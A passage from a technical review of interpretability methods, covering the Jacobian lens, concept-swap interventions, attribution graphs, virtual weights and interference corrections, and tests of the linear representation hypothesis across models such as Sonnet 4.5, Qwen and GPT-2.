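Nanda offers an explanation for why the Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts that the tuned lens misses. The tuned lens uses regression, which captures whatever usually accompanies a concept by the time the model reaches its output, including anything later layers compute from it. A Jacobian measures the effects of infinitesimal changes, which are too small to trigger that later computation, so it should show what the activation already contains.

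A toy example shows how the average Jacobian and regression can differ. Let m be 1 if the activation represents Mars and 0 if it does not. A later layer computes r, which represents "red". The value of r is 0 when m is below 0.4 and 1 when m is above 0.6, and it rises linearly in between. On real inputs m is always 0 or 1, so the slope of r is always 0 and the average slope is too. Regression gives a slope of 1 because r equals m on those inputs. The average Jacobian therefore omits "red" from the readout for "Mars", but it also wrongly predicts that removing Mars would leave "red" unchanged.

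Yan and colleagues use Stein's identity to explain the lens as an approximation to the best linear regression. Nanda's explanation is almost the opposite, because it depends on the lens differing from that regression, as it does for the two-valued m, which is not Gaussian.

Comparing the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens can't answer this question, because the methods differ in several other ways. The tuned lens predicts only the next token, while the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions. The tuned lens also learns a constant that doesn't depend on the activation, and in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from this constant.

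Gurnee and colleagues' appendix also describes a "template lens", which uses no Jacobians and gives some evidence that gradients are not essential. For each of about 12,700 common words, they averaged the model's activations just before the word appeared in a set of passages, subtracted the average for other words, and adjusted for correlations between activations. For single-token concepts, the template lens was about as good as the Jacobian lens at reading and at interventions. However, it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, which fits Nanda's explanation.

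### How much the recipe matters

Gurnee and colleagues varied the method on Sonnet 4.5 and report that their qualitative results held up. The variations help show what the average needs to include:

- **Number of prompts.** With only ten, the lens already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. Going up to 1,000 brought modest improvements.
- **Frozen attention.** They held the attention patterns fixed while computing Jacobians, as Ameisen and colleagues do in attribution graphs. Removing directions found this way could have a larger effect on the output.
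- **Present position only.** They counted only the effect on the same position, t′ = t. Nanda reads the results as showing that this version is only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the gain comes from including later positions.
- **Choice of tokens.** Leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence, or positions followed by punctuation, made no meaningful difference.

The success with ten prompts suggests that local maps from different contexts have a lot in common, at least for the directions that matter in these tests. But ten sequences of 128 tokens still provide more than 80,000 pairs of positions. The tests also score only whether the right concept ranks highly, so they don't show that ten prompts are enough to estimate J_ℓ accurately.

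Jacobians for different pairs of positions vary greatly in size, so a small share of them can dominate the average. Yan and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-8B. The largest effects were mostly those of a position on itself or nearby positions, or involved a few positions that affected or were affected by many others.

Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens using only the pairs with the largest Jacobians. For each prompt, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The average count was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the top 20% and 16.5 with the top 1%. None of their size thresholds helped on two-step facts, so filtering is not a general improvement. Still, the gain with the top 20% complicates the idea that the lens describes a typical context, because it came from discarding most of the contexts' Jacobians.

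### Layers and concepts the lens cannot read

The readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they show the model's next token instead. In Sonnet 4.5, the useful range is about layer 38 to layer 92. *U-Space* (2026), which uses an average Jacobian to study uncertainty in language models, takes its readings at two-thirds of each model's depth.

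Gurnee and colleagues leave open why the method fails in the early layers. Those layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain such content but the average Jacobian can't recover it. Yan and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the errors they measured in Qwen3-8B were largest far from the output.

Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment that is relevant to both possibilities and doesn't depend on the lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of names in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country's value to the other's as the blend changed. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country's value and then switched sharply to the other's.

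They take this as some evidence that the model itself changes at this depth. But a sharp switch also gives a reason for the lens to fail. As in the toy example with m and r, the slope is close to zero on either side of the switch, where ordinary inputs lie, so an average of slopes carries little information about which country the early activation represents. Both explanations could be true, and blended inputs are too artificial to measure how much each contributes.

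Within the useful range, the lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. A model's representation of blackmail appears as the fragment "black", and photosynthesis as "phot". The lens's performance fell steeply as the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. A concept's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

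### Swapping one concept for another

A readout might name a concept that the model doesn't use. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside the model. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for the original concept and its replacement. They find the combination of these vectors closest to the activation h, and call its two coefficients c. They then exchange the coefficients:

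h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

If the coefficients are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap subtracts 2.5 times the spider vector, adds 2.5 times the ant vector, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Applying the swap at every position of the prompt about the animal that spins webs changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 prompts that require two factual steps. In a second test, they applied sixteen functions to countries, months, animals and number words. For example, after swapping France for China, they asked for the country's capital, language and continent in separate prompts.

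| Test | Trials | Replacement's answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts, Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 54% |
| Two-step facts, Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| Two-step facts, Opus 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| Sixteen functions | 192 | 40% |
| Sixteen functions, double strength | 192 | 53% |

The success rates are impressive because the swaps make large changes to the activations using vectors derived from infinitesimal changes. The second test is also good evidence that one vector can serve several computations. But a swap counts as successful if the right answer ranks first, which is much weaker than predicting how far each score will move. Nearly half of the swaps in the second test failed even at double strength, most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

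On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8", by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer. If the "spider" vector simply contained some of the "8" vector, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also estimated each intermediate concept's direction without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They split this direction into two parts, a combination of 25 lens vectors and the remainder. The combination explained only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when they also held the concept's lens coordinates at their normal values. So the lens finds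 a small part of the representation that has most of the effect on this task.

The effect of a swap still depends on the task. In eight passages, the researchers replaced the lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, Sonnet 4.5 said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often on all these tasks. It would therefore be false to claim that the "Spanish" vector controls which language the model uses, even though the vector is easy to read and swapping it changes many answers.

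### Why interventions suffer more than readings

Nanda expects averaged Jacobians to produce noisy directions, and the noise to matter more for interventions than for reading. Suppose a concept's true direction is u, but the lens vector is v = 0.8u + 0.6w, where w is an unrelated direction at right angles to u, and u and w have length 1. If the concept is present with strength 1, the reading is 0.8, which is easy to distinguish from 0.

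Removing everything along v leaves 0.36 of the concept in place and adds −0.48 of the unrelated direction, w. Subtracting 1.25v instead removes the concept completely but adds −0.75 of w, so any change in the model's behaviour could come partly from w. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept, and even a successful swap may have side effects.

### Replications

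Nanda, Blank and Bhatia tried to replicate the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with a lens built from 25 prompts. They had to write new test prompts to suit a weaker model. They report that the translation and misspelled word experiments replicated. They also count word associations as a success, although the scores looked poor because each prompt allowed only one correct answer. Rhymes and arithmetic did not replicate, and Nanda thinks the cause could be mistakes in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities.

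On two-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept at first seemed to work weakly, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy. The vector for Paris might be roughly the vector for France plus a general "capital city" direction, so swapping France for another country would partly swap the capitals too. The swap could then work even if the model answered without first working out the country. Nanda is persuaded by the evidence against this explanation in Anthropic's own models, but the Qwen result means that successful swaps don't always reveal an intermediate step.

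The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens may also be small in some models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two lenses on Minerva-7B by how often they found tokens that the model suppresses in its output. In the middle-to-late layers, the Jacobian lens found them on 25 prompts, and the logit lens found them on 21 of those prompts and no others. If each of the four disagreements were equally likely to favour either lens, all four would favour the same lens one time in eight, so the difference is not statistically significant.

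Nanda nonetheless considers the Jacobian lens better than the logit lens and thinks it takes little enough compute to use widely. Computing the lens requires one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream, but a lens from four prompts took about an hour on eight GPUs for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Nanda recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses and expects it to miss important concepts and raise false alarms.

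### Variables without the computation

For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed Opus 4.5's intermediate results in the order of the arithmetic. The number 21 reached the top of the ranking at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these values mattered at the depths where the lens found them.

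This is strong evidence about what the model stores, but it doesn't show how the model turns 21 into 42. The readout would be the same whether the model doubled the number with a general procedure or looked up a memorised result. Nanda therefore describes the lens as a method for finding a model's variables rather than its algorithms. Averaging makes this limitation worse, because J_ℓ combines all paths from layer ℓ to the output into one matrix and doesn't show which heads or neurons each path used.

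Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found one possible exception. In Qwen, Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean" appeared in the readouts for ambiguous text, such as puns or verse that at first looks like prose. These tokens seem to describe something the model is doing rather than a fact it has retrieved. When the researchers steered against them, the model recognised puns and rhymes less often. But removing the tokens' directions had little effect, and the researchers used only two hand-picked prompts for each type of text. The tokens might accompany the model's attempt to interpret the text without causing it, so even here the lens at best identifies a procedure without explaining its steps.

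## From single-prompt attribution graphs to weights that hold across prompts

Attribution graphs separate the paths that an average Jacobian merges, but each graph describes only one prompt. Some of the numbers in a graph come from weights that are the same on every prompt, so researchers have tried to build a global account of the model from those weights.

### How to compute an edge

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's input is the dot product of its encoder with the residual stream. If the input exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and adds its decoder, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. Training penalises activity, so few features are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature has a separate decoder for its own MLP layer and each later one.

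They trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced the MLP layers, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. An attribution graph therefore adds back the transcoder's errors on its prompt as constants.

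With attention and normalisation fixed as well, the edge from source feature s to target feature t is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the source's activation, and wₛₜ is the sum of the contributions per unit of activation from all the linear paths between the source's decoders and the target's encoder. Suppose the source has an activation of 3 and reaches the target by two paths. The direct path through the residual stream contributes 0.4 per unit of activation. The path through an attention head would contribute 0.2 per unit at full attention, but the head attends to the source's position with a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 0.1. The edge is then 3 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 1.5.

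The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input (apart from any constant bias), but only for one step at a time. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, point out that indirect effects need not be linear, because each feature along the path has its own threshold. If the target in the example has a threshold of 1 and no other inputs, lowering the source's activation from 3 to 1 reduces the target's input from 1.5 to 0.5. The target then switches off and stops affecting later features, even though its input has fallen by only two thirds.

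### Testing the edges against interventions

To estimate how strongly one feature influences another, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale those entering each feature to sum to 1. They multiply the scaled weights along each path between the two features and add the products. They then ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed. The estimated influences and measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, so the graphs ranked the effects fairly well.

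This is useful evidence that the graphs find important connections, but the test doesn't distinguish positive effects from negative ones. The ablations also kept attention patterns fixed, so they couldn't reveal effects that pass through attention. Ameisen and colleagues add that interventions are almost guaranteed to confirm a direct edge, since both depend on the same fixed weights. Interventions are informative when they test whether the graph correctly predicts the knock-on effects.

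Their comparison of the original model with the substitute behind the graph is a more demanding test. One layer after the same change to both, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, even a prediction of the ideal length would have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this stage seems to be in direction rather than length.

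The errors then compounded over later layers, as the bound on chained layer errors allows, and Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting error in size catastrophic. They suspect that frozen normalisation is responsible, since the substitute keeps the old divisor even when a change lengthens the residual stream. Larger transcoders had worse errors in size.

The successful interventions in their case studies are easier tests because Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of related features and check whether the effects go in the expected direction. To change the model's output, they often have to set features to negative multiples of their original activations, because setting them to zero has too little effect. A graph can therefore identify the right features and still be wrong about how much each one matters.

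### What frozen attention hides

In one example, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word, but it doesn't show why the model copied that word instead of another. In simple transformers, an induction head copies a word by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here it would attend to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

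The omission matters when we apply the graph to a new prompt. If we change the last word to "Uncle", an induction head should no longer attend to "Sally". But because attention is frozen, the edges from "Sally" don't change. The graph accurately accounts for what the head copied on the original prompt, but it would still predict "Sally" on the new one.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar failure on a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. Their graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature active on the "B" option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They say that such cases can make their graphs "essentially useless".

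Ge and colleagues recover some of the missing explanation by breaking down attention scores. Since each score is a product of vectors from two positions, it splits into a sum if the residual stream at each position is a sum of features:

score = sum over feature pairs of (activation of p) × (activation of q) × (fixed weight for p and q)

In GPT-2 small, on a text in which "WebM" appears twice, an induction feature promotes "M" at the second "Web". Features for the first "M" supplied most of its activation, 35% of it from a single feature. A graph with frozen attention would show this, but not why the head attended to the first "M". The main contribution to that attention score came from pairing a feature for "Web" at the current position with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the earlier one.

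The weights for these feature pairs are the same on every prompt, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. The score for one position also doesn't determine how much a head attends to it, because that depends on the head's scores for all the other positions too.

Attribution graphs also include only active features by default, so they can omit part of the explanation when a feature's inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar people suppress. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin".

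### Separating fixed weights from activations

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why testing a single prompt isn't enough. Suppose an intervention on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. This doesn't rule out that English surnames also activate the later feature, or that on other prompts the Polish surname feature is active and the later feature isn't.

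Their solution starts from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. A transcoder adds each active feature's decoder dₛ, multiplied by its activation aₛ. The target takes the dot product of the whole sum with its encoder eₜ, so the source's direct contribution is

aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

The activation aₛ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on trained weights. A gradient through the original MLP layer doesn't separate this way, because the layer's slope changes with the input.

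For a cross-layer transcoder, the fixed part is the virtual weight

V = (sum of s's decoders for the layers from s up to t) · eₜ

If these decoders are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the target's encoder is (0.5, 0.25), the virtual weight is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This weight covers only the direct path through the residual stream. Paths through attention heads also have fixed weights, but on each prompt the model multiplies them by how strongly the heads attend.

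A source feature can have the same weight on a target across prompts without always activating it. Ge and colleagues expect a target to become active again when its main source does, unless features with negative weights are active too. For example, a source that contributes 2 on every prompt won't activate the target on a prompt where another feature contributes −3.

Dunefsky and colleagues used "blind" case studies to test how much they could learn from weights. They picked features from GPT-2 small and tried to work out what activated them without reading any of the text. They traced one feature through the weights and activations to surnames, years, an opening bracket and a semicolon, and correctly guessed that it detects semicolons in academic citations.

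They guessed that another feature detects past-tense synonyms of "catch", but it responded only to forms of "caught", and mainly when the word was a participle. Its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, these activations became 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders' weights therefore describe a feature that distinguishes the two uses much less sharply than the model's own feature does. For a third feature, the analysis led to a wrong interpretation. The three cases suggest that weights are a good source of hypotheses about features, but that these hypotheses still need to be checked on text.

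### Interference and two ways to correct for it

A more basic problem is that two unrelated features will usually have a nonzero virtual weight between them, and it may be large. This happens because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

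A positive weight between two features normally has no effect if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from the 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Some of these pairs might be active together in other text. The test is uninformative for large negative weights, because a strong inhibitory weight can itself prevent the two features from being active together.

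They correct for interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together. The expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues also computed, is

ERA = V × average of (aₛ when t is active, otherwise 0)

The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA = V × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

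This weighting is used because weak activations are often harder to interpret. Both corrections give zero for features that are never active together. For the feature that promotes game names, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

TWERA can also change the order of connections that matter. Suppose a target has the same activation whenever it is active. One source has a virtual weight of 0.4 and an activation of 2 on half of those occasions and 0 on the rest. Its average activation is 1, so its TWERA is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Another source has a virtual weight of only 0.01 but an activation of 100 whenever the target is active, so its TWERA is 1. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections with a tiny virtual weight and a high TWERA.

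Inhibition is a more serious problem for both measures. If a source feature always switches its target off, the two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are zero. The more reliably one feature suppresses another, the less important their connection appears. A global account based on these scores could omit the mechanism that suppresses "can't answer" features.

The corrected weights also depend on the text used to compute the averages, and Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that this makes TWERA sensitive to the choice of dataset. Their alternative, WeightLens, uses the weights alone to find tokens that might activate a feature, keeping only connections that are statistical outliers. Because even outlier weights don't always hold across contexts, it then runs the model on each candidate token and discards those that don't activate the feature.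 The method can describe features that respond to particular tokens, but not features that depend on context.

### A readable global graph for two-digit addition

Interference is easier to avoid when the claim covers a narrow range of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, the attribution graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, and together they give 95. On the last-digit path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums ending in 5.

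They call the intermediate feature a lookup table, and simple algebra shows why the model needs something like it. A feature's input is a constant plus one term for each number, so

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" should have a positive input on 1+4 and 2+3. If the feature only adds up separate contributions from each number, its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4 have the same total as its inputs on 1+4 and 2+3. At least one of them must then be positive too, although those sums are 4 and 6. Such a feature therefore can't detect a particular sum in one step, and the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations of numbers.

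Interventions partly confirmed the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph seems to identify the path that determines the last digit, but it doesn't reliably predict the new digit.

To extend the analysis from this one sum to all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they used the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=". They kept features active on at least ten of the prompts and examined all the virtual weights between them. In the smaller 18-layer model, this left 2,931 of 10 million features. Most of the connections now made sense. Features for individual numbers fed into lookup tables, which fed into features for sums, as in the graph for 36 + 59.

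This is a global claim about all 10,000 sums. Restricting the range of inputs removes most of the features that could interfere and lets a researcher plot exactly when each remaining feature is active. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. For a topic like refusal, nobody can list all the relevant prompts, so such mistakes would be harder to find.

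The evidence for the global graph is also mostly that its connections look sensible. A stronger test would use the virtual weights to predict how an intervention changes the answers to sums that the researchers hadn't examined.

### Measuring interference in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a transformer small enough that they could measure what individual virtual weights do. It has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. Because it has no normalisation, every path is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that determine attention. With a correction for the transcoder's error, this version reproduces the original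 model exactly.

The model has about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times as many as the original parameters. The direct path from input tokens to output tokens shows where the increase comes from. Each token has an input vector and an output vector of 256 numbers each, about 2.1 million numbers across all tokens. These determine a weight for every pair of tokens, 16.8 million in all. Training can't adjust all these weights independently, so improving one usually changes others.

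One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Of the three main paths through the model, the direct path from the current token and its position favours "Mrs", the attention path favours "ely" and the MLP path favours "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because it's the only token to which all three give a fairly high score. The top prediction of each path is therefore misleading about how the model completes the word.

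Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight:

- **Effectiveness** is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the model's loss (its average prediction error) rises when they remove the weight. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

For a weight w to an output token with probability p, they estimate effectiveness as

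½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02, over 4,000 times as much. This is how the weight from "IN" to "utions" can be large and still have little effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

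The weight is also harmful because it makes "utions" slightly more likely, which leaves less probability for other tokens, and the correct token in the training data is always one of the others. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T".

### Large weights can be useful, and useful weights can be small

A feature's largest weights are sometimes among its most helpful. This is true of a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights promote parts of Chinese characters. But a feature that responds mainly to French word endings has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting that feature's weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down but left some harmful weights near the top.

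Direct weights are exact, but reading them without the attention path can give the wrong explanation of a feature. For example, the largest direct weights into a feature that detects line breaks in computer code come from the token's position in the text. Position has little net effect on when the feature is active, because it also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input. The feature depends instead on attention to surrounding code, while negative weights from other whitespace tokens prevent it from responding to those tokens.

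In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful. Within each type of weight, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, some were helpful and some were harmful. Effectiveness is therefore good for finding the most important connections, but it can't separate all the useful weights from interference.

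Both measures are averages over text, so they can hide effects that matter only in some contexts. Turner and colleagues found that a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and these effects can cancel like the slopes in the s·x example. Effectiveness avoids this cancellation because it squares the effects. But a weight that matters a lot on one token in ten million still gets a low score, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare misbehaviour.

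### Why the remaining weights are a problem

Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. (A nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits.) The full model's loss is 3.38, and guessing uniformly among the tokens would give 8.32. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more.

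Removing 85% of the virtual weights tests hundreds of millions of them together, so it's stronger evidence than scores for single weights. It shows that most virtual weights hardly matter for average performance. But about 50 million remain, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original model's parameter count, performance fell sharply.

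A better way of choosing weights probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that the full model has tens of millions of weights whose helpfulness is statistically clear. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 8 million weights (2.4%), and keeping 99% would take about 45 million (13.6%). These estimates add up effects measured one weight at a time, so the loss from removing many weights together could be different.

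Rewriting the model was meant to make it easier to understand, and a description with more useful parts than the original has parameters is a poor summary. Spending ten seconds on each of the 8 million weights, without a break, would take two and a half years. Each weight might be easier to interpret than an original parameter, but there are already 8 million of them in a one-layer model with a tiny vocabulary.

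The number of weights depends on the units used to describe the model, though. If 100 adjectives all make the same 100 nouns more likely, a token-to-token description needs 10,000 weights, while a description with one unit for each group needs only one connection and a list of each group's members. Turner and colleagues think finding better units is more promising than improving the scores. They also regard their scores as a way to recognise better units, since most of the weights between such units should be ineffective or harmful. Until someone finds such units, removing interference isn't enough to make even this small model readable.

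### Merging graphs from different prompts

A researcher can also build many attribution graphs and look for what they have in common, instead of starting from the weights. But graphs for similar prompts may not share features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. They had to group related features by hand, and larger transcoders made the problem worse because their features were more specific.

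Two projects automate the grouping. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to group features by what affects them and what they affect, then has a language model describe each group. It found groups responsible for a jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B and used them to steer the model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests a simpler method on 15 reference graphs. This method ignores each feature's layer and position and the connections between features, so it could group features that play different roles. Both methods make a graph easier to read, but a group found on one prompt still has to be checked on others.

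*Circuit-Diff* (2026) gives an explicit rule for merging graphs of the same fact in different wordings. It adds up a feature's scores across token positions, because the positions change with the wording, and then combines the scores Φ from m prompts:

merged score = (average of Φ^ρ over the m prompts)^(1/ρ)

The choice of ρ determines which features count as important. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four prompts, while another scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the rest. With ρ = ½, the merged scores are 1 and 0.25, which favours the feature that recurs. With ρ = 2, they are 1 and 2, which favours the feature with one strong effect. An ordinary average gives both features a score of 1.

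The method discards features that move in opposite directions on different prompts. This avoids misleading averages but removes the features whose role depends on context, such as x in the s·x example. CircuitLens, by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, keeps such cases separate instead. For each input that activates a feature, it lists the earlier features and attention heads responsible. It then clusters inputs with similar lists and describes each cluster separately, so a feature with two different causes can have two explanations.

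Some parts of attribution graphs do recur across prompts. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs that explain the score of a probe instead of the next token. A probe is a linear classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity or truthfulness, in a model's activations. Graphs for different prompts differed in their outer parts but shared a core of features that appeared early and persisted through later layers.

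The features in an attribution graph also depend on which output the graph explains. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing the features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the token on every prompt but lowered the average toxicity score only to 101.8. Merging next-token graphs from any number of prompts could therefore miss much of how the model recognises toxic text.

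Shared parts are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when the parts are large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the overlap between circuits for six tasks as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was mostly between 0.36 and 0.80 for circuits made of whole components with one attribution method, but never above 0.12 for circuits made of neurons. If different tasks use many of the same components, finding those components on every prompt doesn't show that the model does the same thing with them.

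The same connection may also work differently on different inputs. In image generators that gradually remove noise, *DifFRACT* (2026) found that influence shifts from the text to the image during generation, so a graph for one step may not describe the next. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found from different sets of inputs. When two circuits shared a connection, the distribution of its effect over token positions was slightly more similar if both circuits came from the same set. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence that the connections have different functions, because it didn't test whether position-specific circuits from one set of inputs work on another. Merged graphs need a similar test on prompts that researchers didn't use to build them.

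## Evidence on whether concepts are encoded as fixed directions

Virtual weights are the same on every prompt, but they can explain how a model uses a concept in general only if the model encodes that concept with the same vectors everywhere. According to the linear representation hypothesis, it does. Tests of the hypothesis mainly show whether local accounts can be combined into a global one across inputs and, when a representation is curved, across distances within it.

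### Three claims under one name

For a concept such as "the text is in French", the hypothesis can mean any of three things:

- **Reading.** A linear probe can tell from the activations whether the concept is present.
- **Writing.** Adding a vector to the activations changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.
- **Constancy.** The direction that works in one context works in all the others.

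A researcher can confirm reading and writing on a single dataset, but using a direction globally also requires constancy. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The players alternate, so a direction that means "mine" means "black" on one move and "white" on the next. This is the s·x example in a trained network, with x for whose stone it is and s for whose turn it is. The two descriptions of the board contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is, but only "mine" and "yours" have a fixed direction.

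Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks encode all features as directions, from a weak version that covers only some. One counterexample refutes the strong version. Almost nothing refutes the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore state the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature y and one distribution of inputs D. The feature is linearly represented if some fixed W and b satisfy

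average over D of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

Here h(x) is the activation at that layer and ε is the acceptable error. The claim that the model uses the feature is separate, and testing it requires an intervention.

This version is testable, but the result depends heavily on the distribution D. If one probe works on news articles and a different one works on computer code, the feature passes the test on each distribution separately. A claim about both kinds of text requires the same W and b to work on both.

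### A formal version with word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connect reading and writing mathematically. Let λ be a language model's final vector for a context, and γ(y) the vector that converts λ into a score for the word y. Then

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The concept male→female has a direction γ̄ if "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences point the same way, even if their lengths differ. The log-odds for each pair are then a positive multiple of λ·γ̄, so one direction is enough to read the concept for all the pairs.

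Changing one concept without changing others generally requires a different vector from the one used to read it. Suppose the direction for reading gender is (1,0) and the direction for reading capitalisation is (1,1). Adding (1,0) to λ raises both readings by 1. Adding (1,−1) raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the capitalisation reading unchanged.

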